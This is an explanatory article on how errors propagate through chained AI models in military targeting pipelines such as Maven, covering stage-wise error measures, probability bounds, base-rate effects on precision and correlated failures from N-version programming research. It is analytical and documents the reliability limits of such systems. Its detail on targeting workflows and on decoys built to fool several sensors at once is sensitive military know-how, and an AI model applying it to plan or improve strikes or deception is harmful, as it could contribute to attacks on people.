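# Error propagation through chained detection, classification and prioritization models in military targeting

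## What are the stages of an AI-assisted targeting pipeline?

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon or other means to each choice. For most of its history, people did nearly all of it. Analysts studied photographs, staff officers compared the findings with maps and lists, and a commander approved the result. Since the late 2010s, armed forces have given parts of this work to machine-learning models, many of which do a single task. One model finds objects in an image, another assigns each object to a type, and a third scores the objects to set the order in which they come up for attack. Together with the databases they draw on, these models form a pipeline, in which each stage works on the previous stage's output.

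The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, is the best-known American platform of this kind. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that year's war with Iran. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that NATO allies also use the system and that Poland signed a contract for it in late November.

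"Maven" can refer to either Project Maven or the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Project Maven is a Pentagon program dating from 2017, and its products include models that recognize targets in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people work. It takes in those models' output along with many other feeds (US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024), so an error rate for the models does not describe the platform as a whole.

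### One vehicle, from sensor to strike

Suppose a satellite passes over a missile launcher at the edge of an orchard. The satellite may carry an optical sensor, which records visible light, or a synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected radio waves and works through cloud. The next stage receives an image with a time and a position. If leaves or shadow hide half the launcher, the evidence is poor before any model has run.

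The next stage is detection. For each object it finds in the image, the detector produces a rectangular box around the object, a label, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*). Developers train the detector on images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. It can miss a launcher, draw a box around a shed, or put the box in the wrong place. Maven users see each detection as a yellow box on the satellite picture or drone video.

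Classification assigns the boxed object to a type, such as launcher, fuel truck or bus. An error at this stage can drop a launcher from consideration by labelling it a truck, or send a truck to the next stage by labelling it a launcher. Detection and classification are separate tasks, but many current detectors do both in one network.

If a drone is filming, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a track, which records one object's positions over time. If a launcher and a similar-looking farm truck pass each other under a bridge, the tracker can swap their identities and assign everything already established about the launcher to the truck. Fusion combines the track with evidence from other sources, such as a radar emission or an intercepted call, and passes on a single record of the object. Its typical error is a false match, in which the software attaches a genuine signal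 to the wrong vehicle.

Staff then check the record against databases. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, describes how his unit did this in 2023 in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. After an algorithm processes an image, the whole staff sees its detections at the same time. Imagery analysts accept or reject them, and their decisions are also used to improve the model. Staff then check the remaining detections against documents the commander has approved in advance: a list of high-payoff targets, standards for selecting targets, and a matrix of guidance on attacking them. Other databases hold known enemy positions and the no-strike list of protected places. An entry can be wrong or out of date even when every earlier model works perfectly, as seems to have happened before the strike on a school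 in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US intelligence maps did not show that a former military site had become a school.

The prioritization stage ranks the records that passed the earlier stages for attention. In Maven this happens on a digital board. Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) compares it to a Kanban board, with targets moving through columns for stages such as investigation, approval and execution. The software can warn users that intelligence is ageing or that a protected site is nearby. According to Klare, users can also generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. If the ranking is wrong, a real launcher may be so far down the list that nobody reaches it in time, or a wrongly identified object may be at the top.

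A person then receives the target record, with its images and supporting reports, and approves or rejects the target. They can err by approving a false target or rejecting a real one. The amount of work surrounding the decision varies. Drawing on talks with Palantir staff in May 2026, Rozouvan writes in *Special Report* that parts of the process can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier did this from a phone or tablet.

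After approval, the order travels to a firing unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that Maven sends target data and fire orders directly to the Army's artillery control system, so staff don't have to retype them, a slow and error-prone job. This makes the process more reliable, but it also changes how the stages connect. Stanley recalled that the same work used to run across "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. They made copying mistakes, but each of them also had a chance to notice that something looked odd.

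### The same stages in military doctrine

US forces had a sequence for targeting long before they had AI models to assist with it. The joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the pursuit of a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It lists the inputs and outputs of each step, much like the specification for an engineering pipeline.

| Step | Main inputs | Main outputs | Pipeline stages involved |
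|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Commander's priorities, collection plans, sensor data | Potential targets | Detection, first classification |
| Fix | Potential targets, further sensor data | Positive identification, precise location, time available | Classification, fusion |
| Track | Identified target and its position | Unbroken track, updated estimate of how long the target stays vulnerable | Tracking |
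| Target | Located and prioritized target, legal and other restrictions, no-strike list | Validated target, estimate of collateral damage, approval | Database comparison, prioritization, human approval |
| Engage | Approval and chosen means of attack | Order and attack | Transfer to the firing unit |
| Assess | The completed attack | First estimate of damage, possible call for a second strike | Analysis of new imagery |

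The match is loose because the steps can overlap or repeat. If sensors lose the launcher, staff return to the fix step and perhaps to the find step. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps by itself, with what the manual describes as much abbreviated coordination and approval. The number of stages also depends partly on how the analyst divides the sequence. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) splits the naval version into 28 functions.

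Three details in the manual are relevant to error. First, an object in the find step may be labelled "unknown", in which case the search continues. A classifier with a fixed list of types can't give that answer unless its designers add it. Second, the manual defines positive identification as one that comes from observing and analysing the target's characteristics, for instance by sight or by electronic signature. The definition includes no numerical threshold, so somebody else has to decide whether a model's confidence of 0.7 is good enough. Third, for targets that planners chose days or weeks earlier, the six steps only "confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", so an old mistake in a target file can enter the process before any sensor has looked at the place. The manual addresses this risk by advising commanders to let intelligence agencies raise concerns again before an attack,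 especially when considerable time has passed since validation.

### What the public knows about Maven

Much of the platform's design is now public. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six baseline capabilities: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning and execution, computer-vision detections, generative AI, and help with deciding what intelligence to share with allies. Public demonstrations show a user selecting a detected target, comparing the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, ordering the attack and watching the result. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands poised to scale targeting capabilities via Palantir's Maven system*, a Palantir manager said that after a user verifies a detection, the software formats its metadata as a target nomination, which then appears on the target board. By September 2026 the platform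 also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

Large language models add another stage that works on the output of earlier ones. A former chief technology officer of the program has said that they can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude filled this role during the Iran war. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, after a dispute over terms of use, the department was preparing to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October 2026. Any measurements of the chain with Claude in it may therefore already be out of date.

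The accounts by CSIS, Palantir and the Field Artillery Association describe functions, but none gives the confidence a detection needs to appear on a screen, the rule that produces a ranking, or the error rate of any stage. Probasco (2024) deliberately left the system's details out of *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study based on interviews and observation of an exercise, because the system was in operational use. The armed services' handbook, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

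### Measuring error at one stage

A confusion matrix compares each object's true type with the type the model assigned. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a classifier examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers.

| | Reported as launcher | Reported as something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a launcher | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Really something else | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

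Most of the vocabulary of error comes straight from this table:

- A miss is a real target that a stage fails to pass on. There are 2, the launchers reported as something else.
- A false alarm is something that is not a target but that a stage passes on as one. There are 40, all of them ordinary vehicles.
- Recall is the share of real targets that the stage finds: 8 of 10, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of reported targets that really are targets: 8 of 48, or about 17 percent.
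- The base rate is the share of all examined objects that are real targets: 10 of 1,000, or 1 percent.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (8 + 950) / 1,000, or 95.8 percent, even though five out of six of the model's launcher reports are wrong. A program that reported "something else" every time would score 99 percent without finding a single launcher. When targets are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a model recognizes objects that are not targets.

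Precision is more informative but depends heavily on the base rate. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, is given 1,000 vehicles of which 500 are launchers, it finds 400 launchers and raises about 20 false alarms, for a precision of 95 percent. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites Bloomberg's 2024 reporting of roughly 60 percent for Maven, against 84 percent for human analysts. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures was used and what mix of objects the figures were based on.

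A threshold is the confidence score above which a stage passes an object on. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the operators of the classifier in the table required a score of 0.9, it might report only 10 vehicles as launchers, 6 of them correctly, so precision would rise to 60 percent and recall would fall to 60 percent. The better threshold depends on what happens in later stages, so operators cannot choose it from the classifier's test results alone.

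To set a sensible threshold, the model must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right. If 100 detections each score 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and an officer who reads 0.8 as "four in five" will be misled.

Testing a detector also requires a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the true one, because the match is seldom exact. Testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union, and count the detection as correct if the ratio passes some level, often 0.5. For example, if the true box is 10 metres square and the predicted box is the same size but 3 metres too far east, they share 70 square metres and together cover 130, which gives 0.54. The detection counts as correct, but the next stage receives a position that is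 3 metres off. A detection that passes the test may therefore not be accurate enough for the stage that uses it. Karlson and colleagues simulated a gun turret that aimed at the centres of predicted boxes and concluded that the detector was a significant source of aiming error.

These measures each describe a single stage. The measure that matters to a commander, or to someone living near the orchard, is end-to-end reliability, which is how often the whole pipeline gives the right final output under the conditions of use. If an area contains 100 launchers and 55 of them reach the approved list with the right type and location, the pipeline's recall is 55 percent, whatever its detector scored. The list's precision must be measured separately because recall doesn't count false targets. Reliability can also change with conditions, and soldiers told Probasco's team that they had watched an algorithm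 get worse as the weather shifted.

End-to-end performance figures are hard to get because calculating them requires knowing what every object the pipeline handled really was, including the ones it dropped at the first stage. In a war, nobody has that knowledge. Measuring a detector's recall requires only a set of labelled images. Anyone judging such a system will therefore often have scores for its stages but none for the whole pipeline, and must work out what those scores show about the whole.

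## How do the error rates of separate stages combine?

If the stages of a pipeline make errors independently, the probability that all of them are right is the product of their accuracies. Three stages that are each right 90 percent of the time would then all be right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Errors in real pipelines may not be independent, in which case this estimate can be wrong.

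### The chain rule

Take 100 launchers in an area under surveillance. Let S1 stand for the detector finding a launcher, S2 for the classifier giving it the right type, and S3 for the prioritization stage ranking it high enough that somebody considers it. Suppose the detector finds 90 of the 100, the classifier gets 81 of those 90 right, and 73 of those 81 rank high enough. The pipeline has then handled 73 launchers correctly from start to finish, and the three fractions multiply to exactly that:

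90/100 × 81/90 × 73/81 = 73/100

After the first fraction, each denominator is the number of launchers that survived the previous stage. In the notation of probability, this is the chain rule:

P(S1 and S2 and S3) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2)

The vertical bar means "given". P(S2 | S1) is the probability that the classifier is right about a launcher the detector has found. One minus that probability is the classifier's conditional error rate. The rule holds for every pipeline, however its stages are related.

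Developers, however, usually test a classifier on its own set of labelled images. That gives the stand-alone score P(S2), which can replace P(S2 | S1) only if the two stages succeed independently. Independence would mean that the classifier's chance of typing a launcher correctly is the same whether or not the detector found it, which is a strong assumption for two models that use the same pixels. The conditional rate also includes mistakes that a stage inherits, such as a badly placed box. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) splits each module's error rate into a part that originates in the module and a part that comes from the previous stage.

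Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, apply the chain rule to a pipeline that flags insecure functions in software, locates the faulty line and explains the fault. They chose not to multiply the scores for the three stages, because their experiments used different datasets and the scores were not the conditional probabilities the rule requires.

### Limits that hold without independence

The error rates of two stages limit how many targets can get through both, even when the overlap between the errors is unknown. Suppose the detector misses 10 of the 100 launchers, and the classifier would mistype 10 of the 100 if it received all of them. Then 90 launchers get through both stages if the two groups of 10 are the same, and 80 if they don't overlap at all. If the errors are independent, the groups share an average of one launcher, and an average of 81 get through.

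The same reasoning works for any number of stages. The chain does worst when no launcher suffers more than one error, because then every error costs a separate launcher. It does best when all the errors fall on launchers that the weakest stage gets wrong anyway. Writing e for each stage's error rate:

1 − (e1 + e2 + … + en) ≤ P(all stages right) ≤ 1 − (the largest e)

If the error rates add up to more than 1, the lower limit is zero. Aksu (2026) proves both limits in *Odds Law* for pipelines whose output is right only if every stage is right. Occasionally two errors cancel out, as when a tracker swaps a launcher and a truck under one bridge and swaps them back under the next. A pipeline where this happens can do slightly better than the formula implies.

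Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, trace the limits to George Boole in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet in 1935. They note that Fréchet proved nobody can narrow the limits without information about how the events depend on each other. One of the field's "pernicious myths" they list is the belief that analysts may ignore dependence.

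| Stages and score of each | Lower limit | Product, if independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stages at 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 4 stages at 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 6 stages at 90% | 40% | 53.1% | 90% |
| 10 stages at 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |

In a short chain of good stages, the product of the success rates is close to the lower limit, so it can be far below the true chance that every stage is right, but not far above it. Ferson and colleagues also show that the product becomes the lower limit if success at one stage never makes success at another less likely. Positively correlated errors therefore don't reduce the chance that every stage is right, but they do make a stage that is supposed to catch another's mistakes less likely to catch them.

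Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, compared the product of stage success rates with the measured joint success of a pipeline that found names in news text, linked each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigned the entry a type. Each stage had a target of covering the right answer 90 percent of the time. All three stages succeeded together in 86.5 percent of cases, well above the 72.9 percent expected if errors were independent and just under the 90 percent ceiling. Either overlapping errors or stages that beat their targets could explain this result, and the experiment does not separate the two. When Kotte added synthetic stages to make a chain of six, joint success fell to about 53 percent, close to the product.

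If each of the four stages achieves 95 percent on these launchers and inside this chain, the pipeline will find at least 80 percent of them, however the errors are distributed. If it finds only 55 percent, multiplying the 95 percent rates cannot explain the result. The stages' error rates must add up to at least 45 percentage points, an average of more than 11 per stage, compared with the 5 reported in the tests. Most likely, the stand-alone scores no longer apply to the inputs the stages actually receive.

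If the error rate at each step stays the same, a longer chain is less likely to succeed. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of an AI agent in business use, gives the standard example: ten independent steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time will all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. If all 28 functions in the naval version of the targeting sequence had to succeed, independently and at 95 percent each, the whole sequence would succeed 24 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would require each function to succeed 99.2 percent of the time. But dividing the same work into more steps should also make each step less likely to fail, so the number of steps means little without measured error rates for those steps.

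### A search among 10,000 vehicles

So far, "right" has meant that a real launcher gets through the pipeline. The pipeline must also reject everything else, and failures to do so combine differently.

Suppose a pipeline examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles. That makes 90 launchers and 495 others, so only about 15 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The classifier then confirms 90 percent of the flagged launchers and 5 percent of the other flagged vehicles, which leaves 81 launchers and about 25 others. The pipeline's recall is 81 percent, and its precision is 81 out of about 106, or roughly 77 percent.

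Adding the second stage lowered recall from 90 to 81 percent, consistent with the chain rule. Precision rose fivefold because a false alarm now occurs only when both models wrongly flag the same ordinary vehicle. If their errors are independent, this happens for only 0.25 percent of ordinary vehicles (5 percent of 5 percent).

That last figure is the least reliable, because the 495 vehicles looked enough like launchers to trigger the detector, and the classifier may well confirm more of them than it would of ordinary traffic. If it confirmed 20 percent, 99 would remain and precision would drop to 45 percent.

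### What happens when launchers are rarer

Now leave both models exactly as they are and reduce the number of launchers to 10.

| | 100 launchers in 10,000 vehicles | 10 launchers in 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers the detector flags | 90 | 9 |
| Others the detector flags | 495 | about 500 |
| Precision after the detector | 15% | 2% |
| Launchers the classifier confirms | 81 | about 8 |
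| Others the classifier confirms | about 25 | about 25 |
| Recall of the pipeline | 81% | 81% |
| Precision of the pipeline | 77% | 24% |

Recall is unchanged, but three out of four vehicles on the final list are now false alarms, because there are only a tenth as many launchers as before and still almost 10,000 ordinary vehicles that could be mistaken for them.

The general formula appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). With p for the base rate, R for recall and F for the share of non-targets wrongly passed on:

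precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

For a pipeline, R and F are the rates for the whole chain, here 0.81 and 0.0025.

The calculation is easier to follow from stage to stage in odds. In the first case, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99 before any model runs. Aksu proves that a check multiplies these odds by the rate at which it accepts true cases divided by the rate at which it accepts false ones, provided that its errors are independent of the earlier stage's once we know whether the case is true. For both models in the example, this ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. The odds are therefore 18 to 99 after the detector and 324 to 99, a little better than 3 to 1, after the classifier. With only 10 launchers, the odds start at 1 to 999 and end at 324 to 999, or about 1 to 3. A third model of the same quality would raise precision in this harder case to 85 percent but lower recall to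 73 percent.

The same two models would have 99.7 percent precision on a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers, compared with 24 percent in the search for 10 launchers.

Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, measured this effect in a working satellite service. Their classifier searches radar images of the sea for internal waves, which travel below the surface and leave faint bands on it, and experts then check its detections. The service's older model had a precision of 79 percent on a balanced test set but 19 percent in operation, where only about one image in 20 shows a wave. An improved model had a precision of 99.6 percent on balanced data and 92.7 percent at the real base rate, with the same threshold. A search for launchers would typically have a lower base rate. If one object in 1,000 were a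 launcher, a model with the improved model's error rates would have a precision of about 20 percent.

The prediction was still inexact after correcting for the base rate, mainly because the improved model separated waves from other images less well on live data than in the sealed test. When Pinelo and colleagues deployed the model, its precision was 79 percent and its recall was 67 percent.

Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report a harsher case from medicine in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. Eleven teams competed to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus, and their methods were scored on 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Several methods distinguished the two kinds of image well overall, but precision remained low for most of them. Some military searches have an even greater imbalance. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature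 Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) describes a drone survey for small landmines in which 248 of 5,901,005 pixels belonged to a mine. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other pixels would produce about 24 false detections for every mine pixel.

The base rate is also likely to change during a war. If strikes destroy 90 of the 100 launchers in the example and the amount of other traffic stays the same, the pipeline's precision falls from 77 percent to about 25 percent, even though the models have not changed. Successful strikes may therefore leave a precision figure from the first week of a campaign badly out of date by the fourth.

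### A real search for missile sites

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-stage search of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, which contained 16 known sites. The study is old for this field, but it reports the counts at each stage, which published accounts of military systems generally don't.

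The first-stage detector averaged 99.4 percent accuracy in cross-validation on a set with four negative images for every site. Over the whole region, it scored about 19.7 million overlapping image tiles. After the software grouped neighbouring detections, 354 candidate sites remained. These included all 16 real sites and 338 false alarms, so recall was 100 percent and precision was 4.5 percent.

The second stage searched each candidate for parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and combined the results. One version cut the false alarms from 338 to 39 and kept every real site, which raised precision to 29 percent. A stricter version cut the false alarms to 11 and raised precision to 58 percent, but missed one of the 16 real sites.

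This is good evidence that a second model can remove most of the first model's false alarms, at least when the two models detect different things. It is weaker evidence about misses, because the team could count only sites that were already known, and two of the 16 were known because an earlier automated search had found them. A site that every analyst and model had missed would not have lowered the recall figure.

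### Why misses are harder to undo than false alarms

Each stage can keep or discard what it receives, but it cannot recover what an earlier stage discarded. The pipeline's recall can therefore only fall or stay level from one stage to the next, and it can never exceed the recall of the first stage. If a detector finds 90 percent of launchers, the pipeline will find at most 90 percent, even with a perfect classifier. Precision is not limited in this way, because any later stage with useful information can remove a false alarm. That information may be very simple. In the landmine survey, several of the larger false alarms coincided with panels and markers that people had placed in the field for calibration and mapping, and the paper suggests masking such known objects before anyone reviews the candidates.

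False alarms are also easier to find than misses. In the 10,000-vehicle example, every false alarm has a record that a reviewer can open, with an image, a position and a score. The 10 launchers that the detector missed are among the 9,415 vehicles it did not flag, and an auditor who examined 1,000 of those vehicles at random would expect to find about one launcher. The 9 launchers that the classifier rejected are much easier to find and recover, provided that the system keeps its rejections, because they are in a file of only about 480 vehicles.

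Analysts who accept or reject detections give developers a steady supply of corrected false alarms to count and use for training. Misses go unrecorded unless someone searches the discarded material. Over time, this skews what an organization learns about its own system. Users may see fewer errors each month while the pipeline's recall stays flat or declines.

A miss can be corrected from outside the chain by a new pass of the sensor, a different sensor, or a better model run on the old images. The ocean-wave service's operators accept some misses to save their experts' time, because its satellites return to the same places every 12 days and the operators reprocess the whole archive whenever they adopt a new model. Pinelo and colleagues add that reprocessing recovers chance misses but not systematic blind spots, so they require a recall of at least 80 percent when they choose a threshold.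 Internal waves recur in the same places, but a mobile launcher may have fired and left before the next pass. False alarms can also be corrected only for a limited time, since no later stage can remove one after the weapon has been released.

### Moving the threshold

Early misses are hard to recover, so designers have a reason to set the first threshold low and let later stages filter out the extra false alarms. The next table applies this to the 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles. The classifier stays the same throughout. The detector's error rates are invented but follow a typical trade-off curve.

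| Detector threshold | Launchers flagged | Others flagged | Launchers confirmed | Others confirmed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73 | 99 | 66 | 5 | 66% | 93% |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 81 | 25 | 81% | 77% |
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 88 | 99 | 88% | 47% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 7 launchers and 74 false alarms to the final list, and gives the classifier 3.5 times as many vehicles to process. That may be worthwhile if another good check follows and there is enough time to carry it out, but it probably isn't if the list goes straight to a hurried officer.

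The ocean-wave service did the opposite with its older model, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. False alarms fell from 26,472 to 6,193 and precision rose from 19 to 46 percent, but recall fell from 96 to 82 percent. The higher threshold avoided about 20,000 wasted reviews but missed more than 900 additional real waves.

A threshold that works on one dataset can fail completely on another. Le and Huynh chose a threshold for their first stage on one set of software and then applied it unchanged to a chronological test set, in which 3.4 percent of functions were insecure. The model still tended to score insecure functions above safe ones, but hardly any score reached the threshold. Its recall was zero in all five runs, while its accuracy was 96.6 percent. In a chain, the locating and explaining stages would have received no insecure functions, however good those stages were.

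A better threshold would have helped there, but changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Pinelo and colleagues point out that recalibrating a model's scores has the same limitation, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the cases and so leaves precision unchanged if recall has to stay at 80 percent. Training the model on a wider variety of images without waves did help, raising precision by 4.5 percentage points at the same recall.

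## Why do the errors of different models fall on the same cases?

The 77 percent precision in the search among 10,000 vehicles depends on the two models' errors being independent. In practice, both models process the same image, so whatever caused the detector's error, perhaps a long flat cargo bed or a shadow shaped like a launch rail, may also cause an error in the classifier.

The errors of different stages are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Sometimes they have a common cause, a single fault that makes several stages fail together. But models with no fault in common can also fail together, because some cases are harder than others.

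### What the stages of a pipeline share

A detector and a classifier usually work on the same image. If leaves hide a launcher's wheels and tube, both models lack the same evidence, and training a better classifier can't recover it.

Two models may also share training data or a base model, the general-purpose network that developers adapt to a particular task. If every launcher in the training images stood on bare ground, a launcher in an orchard is unfamiliar to both models. If the people who labelled the images mistook one kind of crane truck for a launcher, both models learn the mistake.

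Weather and camouflage can affect every model that depends on the same kind of sensor. A net over a launcher, for example, lowers its contrast for all optical models. Adding another sensor helps if the two respond differently, as when low sun blinds a camera but leaves a radar's range measurements intact. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives that example and also describes faults that extra sensors may not fix. Software can freeze or delay the data before fusion, and a calibration fault can shift every position while each sensor still appears to work normally. On a drone, a wrong camera angle could place a launcher in the neighbouring farmyard in everything that analysts derive from the flight.

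Opponents who use deception deliberately try to make different models err on the same cases. A good fake missile launcher has the right outline to fool a camera, metal reflectors to fool a radar and a heater to fool an infrared sensor. The error correlations that developers measure on ordinary test images therefore probably understate how much a capable opponent can make errors overlap.

Finally, several stages may check an object against the same reference database of enemy sites, so a wrong entry causes the same error in all of them. This may be how a school in Minab remained a target.

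Each remedy addresses only some of these causes. Using a classifier from another company may remove the shared training data, but the image, the weather, the decoy and the database are still shared. Adding a radar changes the image and reduces some of the trouble with weather, but it doesn't change the database.

### Why separate development is not enough

The theory of correlated errors comes from software engineering. To make critical programs more reliable, some engineers had several teams write the same program separately, then ran all the versions and took a majority vote. N-version programming, as this is called, works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out when separately written programs would fail independently.

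Their model contains two random draws. One picks an input from those that occur in use, and the other picks a program from all those that developers might have written. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these possible programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. Now draw two programs separately. On any particular input their failures are independent, and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

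P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so its square is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so the failures are independent only in that case.

Suppose two models each fail on 1 percent of inputs, but all the failures occur within a hard 2 percent, where each model independently fails half the time. Both then fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5 percent of all inputs. Multiplying the overall failure rates would give 0.01 percent, one-fiftieth of the actual rate. When the first model fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the second model also fails is 50 percent instead of 1 percent.

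If launchers under trees are hard for any detector to find, detectors built by separate teams will tend to miss the same launchers, even if the teams share no data, code or ideas.

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

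P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose A is a model for optical images and B a model for radar, each with its own hard 2 percent of inputs. If the hard inputs are the same, both models fail on 0.5 percent of cases. If half of them are the same, both fail on 0.25 percent. If none are the same, the models never fail together, whereas they sometimes would if their errors were independent.

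Negative correlation is attractive, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed both models and saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system before measuring it. They also point out that diversity can reduce accuracy. If method B is much worse than A overall, one program from each may fail together more often than two programs from A. Littlewood applied the same reasoning to redundant systems more generally in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

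### Twenty-seven programs for one missile decision

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment on independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to work separately and write the same program from a single specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

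Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231. In the first analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the pattern.

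The result drew sharp criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the students who wrote the versions had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They said their own experiments had produced different results. Joseph also objected that the experiment counted the whole system as having failed when most versions gave wrong answers that differed from one another, even though a vote would find no agreement and so wouldn't accept a false result.

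Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed on only 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The most recent UCLA experiment had counted faults in the code, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that it had tested whether failures coincided. The distinction matters because many of the coincident failures in their data came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The same kind of input triggered these faults, much as the difficulty model would suggest. In reply to Joseph's definition, they said that a system has failed if it produces no answer when it needs one.

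Their strongest point is that a NASA-led group that included Kelly replicated the result. The group tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. Joseph's objection has some merit for programs with many possible outputs, but little for a targeting pipeline. A model deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher can give only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong about the same vehicle always agree.

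Knight and Leveson claimed only that their 27 programs did not fail independently, not that redundancy was useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a majority vote among three of the programs failed on average about a tenth as often as a single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by different agent systems, and the researchers traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous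 parts of the specification. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

### How often AI models err together

For a pair of models, one number can summarize the overlap. The correlation ρ between their errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models accept the same false item:

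P(both accept) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

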